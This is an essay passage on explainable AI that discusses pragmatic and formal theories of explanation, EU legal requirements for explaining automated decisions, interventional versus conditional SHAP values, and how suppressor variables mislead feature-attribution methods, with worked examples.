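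Someone who understands every word of a short model can still explain its prediction with irrelevant conditions. Suppose Rudin's rule list predicts an arrest for a man of 22 with five prior offences. A reader who goes down the list may say that he is too old for the first rule, has too many offences for the second and meets the third. This is true, but his age is irrelevant, because the list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. *No silver bullet* argues that, in general, people who inspect trees and rule lists by hand cannot rely on finding explanations free of such redundant conditions. It proposes using a program to compute explanations without them, which is fast for models of this kind.

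Fleisher defines a model as interpretable for a stakeholder if that stakeholder can understand it well enough. A bank could therefore publish a scoring model that is interpretable for its auditors but not for the customers it refuses loans.

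## Whether explanation depends on who asks and why

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an explanation depends on who asks for it. The same question arises for a scoring model that auditors can understand but customers cannot. Some philosophers think an explanation is an answer to somebody's question, so nothing counts as an explanation until we know what that person was asking. Others compare explanations to mathematical proofs, which are valid or invalid whoever reads them.

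### A refused loan and two contrasts

The best-known account of explanations as answers comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, identifies a why-question by three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of consideration counts as a reason. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P and A are true and the other members of X are false. The word "because" adds only that A bears the relation R to P and X.

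Take an invented bank that scores applicants by

score = income in thousands of pounds − 15 × number of missed payments

and lends to anyone who scores at least 30. Ana earns £30,000 and has missed one payment. She scores 15, the bank refuses her, and she asks why.

An applicant may want to know why the bank refused her rather than accepting her. If the relevant facts are those in her application that made the difference, she can get two correct answers. Either an income of £45,000 or a clean payment record would have given her a score of 30, which was enough to be accepted.

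But suppose the bank lent to her colleague Ben, who also earns £30,000, and she asks why it refused her and not him. Her income is no longer a good answer, because Ben's is the same. The missed payment still is, because it is the only difference between them. The good answers have changed even though the topic and the model have not.

The relevance relation can also change while the topic and contrast stay fixed. Van Fraassen points out that someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that the body's tissues need oxygen. Similarly, Ana might want to know the purpose of the bank's rule. A good answer would then be that people who have missed a payment default more often, if they do, even though this fact is not part of the calculation that produced her score.

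Van Fraassen's account also covers questions that people should reject. A question arises only if the background knowledge of the people involved implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and leaves at least one relevant answer possible. If the bank had refused Ben too, nobody could explain why it refused Ana rather than Ben.

Once a question arises, people can still rank the answers by how probable each is, how strongly it favours the fact being explained over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. Van Fraassen illustrates the last test with a university that admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of applicants. If Janet applied to history and was rejected, "she applied to history"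 is a better explanation than "she is a woman", because her sex makes no further difference to her chances once we know the department.

He is less confident about this ranking than about the rest of his theory. To judge how strongly A favours the topic, people have to set aside some of what they know, including the fact that the topic is true. He cannot say how they choose what to set aside, and he thinks the choice also depends on context. He concludes that explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and that earlier philosophers failed because they left out the context.

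### What people select and what they understand

Tim Miller brought the idea of contrast to explainable AI with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 survey of research in philosophy and psychology. He found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they do not mention the alternative. They also pick out one or two of an event's many causes, often those that were unusual or that somebody could have controlled. His example is a program that identifies arthropods in pictures. A spider has eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, but if a user asks why the program chose "spider" rather than "beetle", it need only reply that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six.

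Miller's findings are about the explanations people ask for and accept, which may not be the ones they should accept. Ana might be satisfied with an explanation that mentions only her income, and so never challenge the recording error that produced the missed payment. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, complains that researchers who use pragmatic theories in AI tend to describe how people use the word "explanation" without asking what people should require of one.

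Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, include the recipient in their definition of explainability. They define it as reasoning applied to transparent insights into a system, interpreted using background knowledge and placed in a specific context, so that a chosen group of people understands it. Transparent information alone is therefore not enough. They illustrate this with decision trees of different sizes.

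People also differ in how much they need to understand. Sokol and Flach describe one person who knows that flipping a switch turns on a light, and another who knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats a filament. Both can light the room, though knowledge of circuits also applies to other devices. Sokol and Flach want explanations to work like conversations, in which the recipient can ask for a different contrast or more detail, or dispute what she has heard. On their account, an explanation of Ana's refusal might take several exchanges, and its success would depend on what she understood at the end.

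Páez treats understanding as an ability, which makes it possible to test. In his view, a person understands a system to the extent that she can use what she knows about it, for example to predict what it would do with a different input, repair it, or game it. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that tested whether people could identify the factor that decided a piece of a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. People given counterfactual explanations did no better at either task than people given none. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the decisive factor but not predict new advice.

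This is a stricter standard than user satisfaction. The investors in Breiman's story, who were happy with any decision tree their stock-picker showed them, might have failed both tests. But the standard varies with the person. Páez expects scientists to need a detailed account of causes, while a small decision tree that only approximates the model may be enough for other users. He thinks researchers should stop looking for a definition of explanation and speak of "understandable AI" instead.

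### The comparison with proof

Carl Hempel, whose work from the 1940s onwards shaped the modern debate, knew that people use "explain" to mean making something clear to someone. Whether that succeeds depends on the listener, so he set it aside as a matter of pragmatics, the study of how people use language. He wanted to describe the logic of scientific explanation, much as logicians describe proof without asking whether students can follow it. In his deductive-nomological model, an explanation is a valid argument from true premises, including at least one law, to the fact being explained.

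Hempel's model gives a definite test for explanations, but the test is too permissive. We can deduce the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics. We can also deduce the tower's height from the length of the shadow, the position of the sun and the same laws. Both deductions are valid, but only the first seems to explain anything.

Van Fraassen replied with a story in which a tower's shadow does explain its height. A guest on a French terrace complains that the shadow spoils his tea. His host says he built the tower 175 feet high to honour Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 that year. A maid says instead that the host had killed a woman he loved and vowed that at every sunset the shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. Van Fraassen takes this to show that the direction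 of explanation depends on context. The maid's version can also be read as one in which the host's wish for a long shadow explains the height. He had that wish before he built the tower, and the shadow came afterwards.

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, raise the more serious objection that van Fraassen places no limit on the relevance relation. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, describe Kitcher and Salmon's main example. The topic is that President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is his dying on each of the other days of that year, and the relevance relation R is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the planets then counts as a relevant answer. If questioners can choose any relation, then for any two true statements there is some context in which one is the only explanation of the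 other.

Lloyd and Anderson think this misreads van Fraassen, who says that a factor is relevant to an explanation only if it is scientifically relevant, and that context then determines which of those factors matter. Since current science rejects astrology, he can reject the question about Kennedy.

But Kitcher and Salmon argue that any such limit creates another problem for van Fraassen. He thinks science aims only at theories that agree with everything we can observe. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of the same 1980 book, he says that a theory's other virtues may be reasons to use it but are not reasons to believe it. If some relations are objectively relevant, a theory that describes them correctly seems to have a further virtue that doesn't depend on our interests. Lloyd and Anderson reply that he can simply use the relations that accepted science lists as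 objective, and that his critics have no other way of identifying them. They conclude that the two sides would accept and reject the same explanations in practice, and differ only over what objectivity is.

For machine learning, that remaining difference matters less than the limit both sides accept. Once it is clear whether a question is about the model or the world, neither Ana nor the bank can make a factor relevant by taking an interest in it. Ana's star sign cannot explain why the bank refused her, however much she believes in astrology. If the bank had used star signs as an input, hers might well explain the model's output, but not whether she would repay.

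According to James Woodward's theory in *Making Things Happen* (2003), which Watson applied to his patient Jack, a factor is relevant if changing it would change the outcome. This accounts for the asymmetry between the tower and its shadow without appealing to anyone's interests. Making the tower taller would lengthen the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by waiting for the sun to sink would not change the tower's height. Our interests influence what we want explained and which alternatives we consider, but they do not determine what depends on what. If the bank changed the missed payments on Ana's record from one to zero and ran the model again, her score would rise to 30 whether or not anyone had asked for an explanation.

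### Explaining a network by listing its weights

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable, based on a comparison between explanation and proof. Adding premises to a valid argument may make it exhausting to read, but the conclusion still follows. Similarly, a phenomenon does not become less explainable when its explanation becomes more complicated. It may become less understandable, but understandability depends partly on the reader.

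Erasmus and colleagues test this by applying four standard accounts of explanation to a network that judges the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. When it sorted another 8,977 mammograms into four density categories, it agreed with experts on 77 percent of them.

For Hempel's deductive model, they list every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that encode one mammogram, and the rule that the network assigns an image to its most probable category. The classification can be calculated from these premises. For Hempel's statistical model, in which the premises make the conclusion probable, they use facts about the training procedure and data to explain why the network is usually accurate. On Salmon's causal account, an explanation traces the processes and interactions that lead to an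 event, which they take to be the signals passing between the network's nodes. On the new mechanist account, an explanation describes the parts of a system and their activities, in this case the layers and what each does to its input.

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as the process by which people turn one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They count LIME's local approximations as interpretations. They conclude that when accuracy conflicts with anything, it conflicts with understanding. They also conclude that people who call for explainable AI usually already have an explanation and want a more understandable one.

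Páez replies that their thesis is trivial if it means only that something produced the network's output, and false if it means that someone can state a true explanation of the kind Hempel required. A law has to be general, but a list of one network's weights is a long conjunction of particular facts about a device built for one task. The statistical version explains a network's overall accuracy, but Hempel's model was meant to explain single events. Páez also says that talk of signals and mechanisms is only an analogy, since the steps in a network are mathematical operations.

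These objections weaken the labels more than the main claim. Anyone who has the list of weights and the image can calculate the output, even if the list is perhaps not a law of nature. Páez also argues, unconvincingly, that nobody can verify which weights are in use, because many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well. That makes it impossible to recover the weights from the data, but developers who have the trained network can read them from a file.

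Both sides find Woodward's approach hard to classify. Erasmus and colleagues set it aside because it includes elements they consider pragmatic, such as a preference for deeper or more satisfying explanations. Páez thinks it would have suited neural networks better than the accounts they chose, because it needs neither laws of nature nor physical mechanisms.

### What context decides

Philosophers who argue over whether explanation is pragmatic are not always disagreeing about the same thing. Achinstein, who defends a pragmatic account, remarks that critics and champions of the standard models may mean different things by "pragmatic". *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) separates the claim that context selects the relevance relation from the claim that context selects the contrast. Writers often combine the two, and the paper argues that the combined view is flawed.

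Hardly anyone denies that context determines which question is being asked. In his later work, Salmon accepted that people's interests determine which parts of an explanation are worth mentioning. He adopted Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text, which would contain everything relevant to an event. Actual explanations convey small parts of that text. For Ana, it would include the bank's formula, her data and how her score depends on each input, and when she asks about Ben, she is asking for only one part of it.

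The harder case is a full printout of a large network's weights, given to an applicant who cannot read it. Erasmus and colleagues would call it an explanation that she does not understand, while Sokol and Flach would call it transparent information that has explained nothing to her. Both sides can agree that the printout is accurate, that an engineer could use it and that the applicant cannot. This part of their dispute is about which of these facts should decide whether the printout is called an "explanation".

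Less obviously, context also affects how accurate a simplified explanation needs to be, and nearly all explanations of large models must be simplified. Suppose a bank describes its complicated model with a short rule that agrees with it on 95 percent of applications. That may be good enough for a leaflet about how the bank lends, but not for an applicant in the other 5 percent who wants to know what to change. Nothing in the model determines how many errors are acceptable. But once the bank has said what the rule is for, anyone with access to the model can count the errors and see whether the rule is good enough.

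So context affects which facts an explanation covers and helps set the standard that a simplified explanation has to meet, but it does not decide whether the explanation meets that standard. This supports the view of Moshkovitz and colleagues that explainability is not a property of the model alone, without implying that an explanation is good whenever its audience likes it. The uniqueness theorems for feature attribution are similar, since people choose the conditions and a proof then shows that only one method meets them.

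### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

If context matters this much, researchers need a way to specify it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to specify the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the utility u(a, s) of taking action a when the true state is s. They define the value of an explanation as how much it improves expected utility.

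In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The utility is 1 if she orders one and the patient has the disease, 0 if she orders one and the patient is healthy, and ε, a number between 0 and 1, if she orders none. An ideal doctor orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is greater than ε. Say ε is 0.5 and 20 percent of patients are ill (an invented figure). If she knows nothing else, she should never order a biopsy, and her expected utility is 0.5. If X-rays told her exactly who was ill, it would rise to

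0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

Information about individual patients could therefore add at most 0.1 to this ideal baseline. Guo and colleagues call this maximum gain the theoretic value of explanation. For real hospital records and chest X-rays, with ε at 0.5, they estimate it at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They recommend calculating it before testing any explanation on people, because if the possible gain is tiny, a disappointing result is weak evidence against the explanation.

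They also prove that many explanations are worthless to an ideal user. LIME scores, for example, are calculated from the case and the model's prediction. Someone who already has both, and who uses them perfectly, learns nothing more about the patient from the scores. If X stands for the features, Ŷ for the prediction, Z for the explanation and R for the best achievable expected utility, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

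Such an explanation can help only people who have not made full use of the information they already have. Its value therefore depends on the user as well as the decision. Guo and colleagues measure how well people do without the explanation to see how much they could improve.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they were not very good at unaided. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations made almost no difference. The reanalysis found that those explanations contained little useful information beyond what people's own judgments already reflected, so researchers could have predicted the result before running the study.

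The hotel experiment also shows a limit of the proposal. The decision framework can measure whether something helps with a decision, but something can help without being an explanation. Highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges for random highlighting and LIME overlap considerably. Random highlighting helped with the decision despite having no fidelity to the model, perhaps because it made people read more carefully.

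The same method works when the uncertain state is a fact about the model. Guo and colleagues trained two networks, one of them on toxic comments, and asked a language model standing in for a human auditor to identify which one that was. They showed it the most important features that a separate tool had found in a network's internal activity. One feature did not help, but five raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points. An ideal auditor would have got nearly all the available information from three. The gap between the actual and ideal auditor suggests that training the auditor might help more than finding more features.

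When nobody can specify the utility, Guo and colleagues compare explanations across a class of decision problems. If one explanation is at least as informative as another for every problem in the class, we can prefer it without knowing which problem the user has. This is the closest their framework comes to ranking explanations without context, but the ranking still depends on the population the cases come from. It also may not rank every pair, because one explanation may be better for one decision and worse for another.

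Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* applies the proposal to someone like Ana, who has to decide whether changing something before she reapplies is worth the effort. A reader of the post raised a good objection. An AI counsellor might correctly advise a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it, and explain that the department mistreats women. She might then enrol out of indignation. The explanation would have made her decision worse, measured by her expected regret, but she would have learned something she had every reason to want to know. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have misdescribed the decision. Until it does, the framework is most useful where people agree on what a good outcome is and least useful where they want an explanation so they can dispute the goal.

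### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) mainly concerns people who want to dispute a decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked what that phrase means.

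The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

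The list of weights that Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation would therefore fail the legal test. A pleasant story that misdescribed the calculation would also fail, because the company must explain what it actually did. The Court reasoned that the explanation must be intelligible because the right exists to let people check and challenge the decision. Its suggestion about different data is close to Ana's question about why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, which the bank could answer without publishing its formula. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

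The ruling concerns a company's duties to the people it assesses, and judges can decide those without settling what an explanation is. If a model has hundreds of inputs, thousands of different changes to them may reverse a refusal, and the Court did not say which of these changes the company should mention.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision, such as a bank assessing creditworthiness. A person has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In November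 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying the chapter on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is outside that chapter but covers only systems the chapter classifies as high-risk, so a delay could leave the right with nothing to apply to in the meantime.

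## Faithful to the model or faithful to the data

The Court's ruling settles what a credit agency's explanation must be faithful to. Most users of explanation methods have no such ruling to follow, and what their explanations are faithful to may depend on the software they use. SHAP is the best-studied example. Its scores are Shapley values, but the two main ways of computing these for a model can produce different scores for the same prediction.

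### Two ways to leave a feature out

Shapley values divide the earnings of a group of players who work together. Let v(S) be what the players in a set S can earn without the others. The players arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which her arrival raises the earnings. Her Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. With m players, player j gets

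φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the players in S arrive before j. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only this division has. The payments add up to the total, equal contributors get equal payments, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and payments from two games combined are the sum of the payments from each.

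In SHAP, the players are features, and v(S) is the output we expect from the model when we know only the features in S. Most models need all their inputs, so we have to fill in the unknown ones. The interventional version draws them from their usual distribution, whatever the values of the known features:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version draws them from cases that share the known values:

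v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Take the model f(x) = x₁, which ignores its second input. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and we want to explain the output for the input (1, 1). If we know nothing, we expect an output of 0. If we know the first feature, or both, the output is 1. The two versions differ only when we know just the second feature:

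Interventional: v({2}) = E[X₁] = 0

Conditional: v({2}) = E[X₁ | X₂ = 1] = 0.8

There are two orders of arrival, each with probability ½. The interventional scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6

φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

Each pair of scores adds up to 1, the difference between this output and the average output. The scores 1 and 0 show which inputs would change the output if we changed them and held the others fixed. The scores 0.6 and 0.4 measure how much learning each value helps someone guess the output, averaged over the orders in which she might learn the values.

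### Opposite advice about SHAP

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so they approximated it with the interventional version, which gives the same result if the features are independent.

Aas and colleagues regard the approximation as a fault and offer better estimates of the conditional version. In a simulation with ten features, the original method had an average error of 1.18, and their best method had an average error of 0.20. They also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that lowered the predicted risk most under the original method raised it most under theirs.

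A reversal like that would matter a great deal to the customer, but we can't determine from the simulation which answer she should get. Aas and colleagues measured error as the distance from the exact conditional values, so their results show that they estimate those values well. We still need a separate reason to use conditional values in the first place.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP's approximation was right and its definition wrong. They distinguish a person's real features from the algorithm's inputs, which are the numbers entered into it. Real features may influence one another, but the inputs affect only the output. Changing one input leaves the others as they were, so Pearl's do-operator gives the interventional version. In their example, the model is f(x) = x₁ and two yes-or-no features always agree.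 The conditional version gives half the credit to the feature the model ignores. They warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional distributions more accurately.

Their approach has a drawback, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Changing one input alone can produce impossible cases. For a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, the interventional version may require predictions for pregnant men. The scores then depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data, which is a fact about the model but perhaps not one the user wanted to know.

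### Loans and genes

Chen, Lundberg and colleagues think the choice depends on the application. For a rejected loan applicant, they want scores that are true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features in two ways, by interventional and by observational Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features, one after another, with the average for all applicants. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

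This result was almost bound to come out as it did. In a linear model with coefficients β and feature means μ, the interventional score of feature i is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

which is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature is set to its mean. The example is a good illustration of what interventional scores measure, but it gives little independent evidence for them.

Chen and colleagues' biology example is a fairer test. They took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes, out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that drops most features and tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes. Interventional scores give the dropped genes no credit, even if the lasso kept the wrong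 member of the group. Conditional scores spread credit among correlated genes, and the resulting ranking included more of the 40 genes at every cutoff than the interventional ranking did.

Spreading credit also gives some to genes that are merely correlated with the important ones. A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests may accept that, since the tests will rule those genes out. Chen and colleagues add that an elastic net, another linear model, already spreads weight across correlated genes during training, so even its interventional scores reflect the correlations.

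The difference is clearest for a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. When they included body mass index in the conditional explanation, it received some of the credit because it is correlated with the other features. This is an error for someone who wants to know what the model uses, but it could be a useful clue for an auditor who suspects that a bank's model relies on stand-ins for race.

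### Whether naming the target ends the quarrel

Watson argues that the disagreement disappears once people say whether they want the explanation to be faithful to the model or to the data. If Jack, the patient with the unexpected diagnosis, suspects that the model misdiagnosed him because of his race, he needs to know how the model treats race, so interventional scores are suitable. If his doctor trusts the model and hopes it has found an unknown sign of the disease, she should use conditional scores. Watson therefore thinks it is a mistake to call either kind of score an improvement on the other.

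He is right about the example with f(x) = x₁. Neither the model nor the data makes 1 and 0 more correct than 0.6 and 0.4 until we specify a question. But as Freiesleben and colleagues objected in response, the conditional version shows only associations unless we add causal assumptions. Suppose the true outcome is X₁, so the model is perfect. The second feature still gets 0.4, although changing it would not affect the outcome.

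Sarpong and Commey (2026), surveying the dispute in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also assign the two versions to different questions. The interventional version describes how forcing a feature to a baseline value would change the prediction, and the conditional version describes how observing the feature changes the expected prediction. They endorse an earlier recommendation that every paper state which version it computes. They recommend interventional scores for "mechanism discovery", whereas Chen and colleagues prefer conditional scores for biological discovery, so anyone using the word "mechanism" needs to specify whether they mean a mechanism in the model or in the system the data describe.

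The credit each feature gets also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the model f(x) = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because it is the only one that changes.

Researchers also use the distinction between model and data to set goals for new methods. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates Shapley values for models that outsiders cannot query, using only the inputs and predictions. Many models could produce the same predictions but have different Shapley values. If two features are always equal in the data, for instance, f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ give identical predictions, but interventional Shapley values give all the credit to x₁ for the first model and to x₂ for the second. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore aim to be "true to the data", and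 train a network on synthetic datasets to estimate the most plausible values. It performed about as well as methods that were given between two and ten real SHAP explanations. But a rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's own model works, and an estimate based on how such models usually behave may be wrong about it.

### A useful feature that is unrelated to the outcome

Suppose a disease depends on how high a patient's blood pressure is for her age, but is equally common at all ages. A model given only blood pressure will confuse sick patients with healthy older ones. If it is also given their ages, it can subtract the normal effect of age on blood pressure and predict better, although age alone does not help predict who is sick. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use an example like this in *Explainable AI needs formalization* to introduce suppressor variables, which improve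 a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Their Example A reduces the idea to two features:

X₁ = Y + H₁

X₂ = H₂

Y is the target, equally likely to be 1 (sick) or −1 (healthy). H₁ and H₂ are noise, unrelated to Y. Each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

X₂ is pure noise, so a model that uses it alone is right half the time. The best rule using X₁ alone predicts "sick" whenever X₁ is positive. This rule misses a sick patient only if H₁ is below −1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The error rate is the same for healthy patients, so the accuracy is about 84 percent.

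With both features, we can use X₂ to estimate the noise in X₁. The best estimate of H₁ is 0.8H₂, and subtracting it gives

X₁ − 0.8X₂ = Y + (H₁ − 0.8H₂)

The remaining noise has a variance of 1 + 0.64 − 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The model now makes an error only if a standard normal variable falls below −1/0.6, or about −1.67, so its accuracy rises to 95 percent.

No other rule does better, because when two normally distributed classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. Here that gives (1, −0.8). Dividing these weights by √1.64 to make their squares add up to 1 gives about 0.78 and −0.62.

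X₂ will look important in any test that removes a feature and checks for a loss of accuracy. Deleting X₂ lowers accuracy from 95 to 84 percent, and retraining the model doesn't help, because 84 percent is the highest accuracy possible with X₁ alone. The loss is even larger in Breiman's test, which shuffles X₂ among patients, so that the model subtracts another patient's noise. The variance rises to 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 and accuracy falls to 78 percent, which is worse than leaving the feature out.

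Researchers often use removal tests to check other explanation methods, on the principle that deleting an important feature should make the predictions worse. A method that highlights X₂ would pass, because the test measures whether the model's predictions depend on the feature, not whether the feature is related to the disease.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what many popular methods do in this example. LIME, partial dependence plots, gradients and both versions of SHAP all assign X₂ some importance. For the input (1, 1), the paper's formulas give X₁ and X₂ interventional SHAP scores of 0.78 and −0.62, and conditional scores of about 0.41 and −0.25. Conditional SHAP still gives X₂ a score because, once we know X₁, X₂ helps us estimate how much of X₁ is noise. The smallest change that reverses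 the model's decision also involves X₂, so a counterfactual explanation could suggest altering something that has no bearing on the disease.

Keeping only the features with the highest scores doesn't help. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is −cs₁/s₂, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. If the noise in X₁ is three times as large as the noise in X₂, the suppressor's weight is more than twice the magnitude of the only informative feature's weight.

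### What the formula leaves out

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features statistically associated with the target. They argue that people need methods with this property whenever they use attributions to check a model, make a scientific discovery or choose an intervention. They conclude that people cannot interpret even simple models unambiguously without knowing how the training data arose.

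By the formula above, the weights 0.78 and −0.62 are also the best possible for a different data distribution, in which the noise in the two features is independent and X₂ averages −0.8 for sick patients and 0.8 for healthy ones. Here, though, X₂ is a real sign of the disease and by itself predicts it correctly 79 percent of the time. Someone who has only the model cannot tell which distribution the data came from, even though the model is a sum of two terms that anyone can calculate by hand.

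That strongly supports Haufe and colleagues on how a feature relates to the outcome, but it doesn't show that a readable model is uninterpretable in every sense. Without the training data, a person with the two weights can still predict the output for any patient, see whether each input raises or lowers it, and work out what change would reverse it. Rudin's three-rule list is just as easy to follow whether or not age is a cause of reoffending.

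Knowing the distribution may not be enough either. Asthma was statistically associated with survival in the pneumonia records, so a method with the association property could have given it importance without showing that the association came from how hospitals treated asthma patients.

### Whether crediting a suppressor is a mistake

A defender of SHAP can reply that the model does use X₂. If we change X₂ and hold the other input fixed, the output changes, and if the instrument that records X₂ breaks, the predictions get worse. An engineer who deleted X₂ because a method gave it no importance would lose 11 points of accuracy.

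As a claim about the model, this is correct, and Haufe and colleagues grant most of it. They say that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model actually uses, and that a developer may want exactly this to prune the others. They object that the list doesn't show why the model uses a feature. They also question the idea of "using" a feature, because the best model may use a suppressor to make its output independent of that suppressor. In Example A, the output is uncorrelated with X₂ across patients, although changing the input X₂ for one patient changes the output. Janzing's distinction between real features and the numbers entered into the model explains how both can be true.

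The difference matters when the feature is protected. Suppose Y is an applicant's ability to do a job, X₁ is a test score, and X₂ measures family wealth, which raises test scores through coaching but has nothing to do with ability. The best model gives wealth a negative weight to cancel the effect of coaching. An auditor who sees the weight may conclude that the model discriminates and have the feature removed. The company then uses the test score alone, whose correlation with wealth is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The original model's output had no correlation with wealth, so removing the feature has introduced the kind of dependence the auditor wanted to prevent. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly notes that attributions alone are not enough to distinguish suppression from a model's reliance on a misleading shortcut.

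So the attribution correctly describes the model, and the auditor is wrong to read it as a claim about the world. This is Watson's ambiguity again, but here switching from interventional to conditional SHAP would not have prevented her mistake. She needed to know how wealth, test scores and ability were related.

It is less clear how often such mistakes happen. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread in real data, but *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that their effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

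### Methods that try to reject suppressors

Some methods give X₂ no credit in Example A. One is the conditional curve that Laura drew for her pupils, which shows the average prediction among cases with a given value of one feature. Another, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, and that covariance is zero for X₂. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

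*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to single predictions of more complicated models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model near one case, such as LIME provides. It then uses real data from around that case to measure how well the approximation's output predicts each feature. If the output carries no information about a feature, that feature should get a score near zero. PatternLocal uses the approximation's output instead of the true outcome because otherwise it would explain the task and not the model.

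They illustrate this with two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂. The label is positive if the signals have the same sign and negative otherwise. The model's inputs are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where d is noise, so the third feature is useful only for removing the noise from the other two. LIME, SHAP and gradients gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

The accompanying proof that PatternLocal's score for the third feature is exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which differ from those within a small neighbourhood. For normally distributed features like these, the covariances shrink towards zero faster than the variances as the neighbourhood gets smaller, so the scores approach those of the original linear approximation, including its nonzero score for the suppressor. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how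 the features share noise, but narrow enough for a linear approximation to describe the model.

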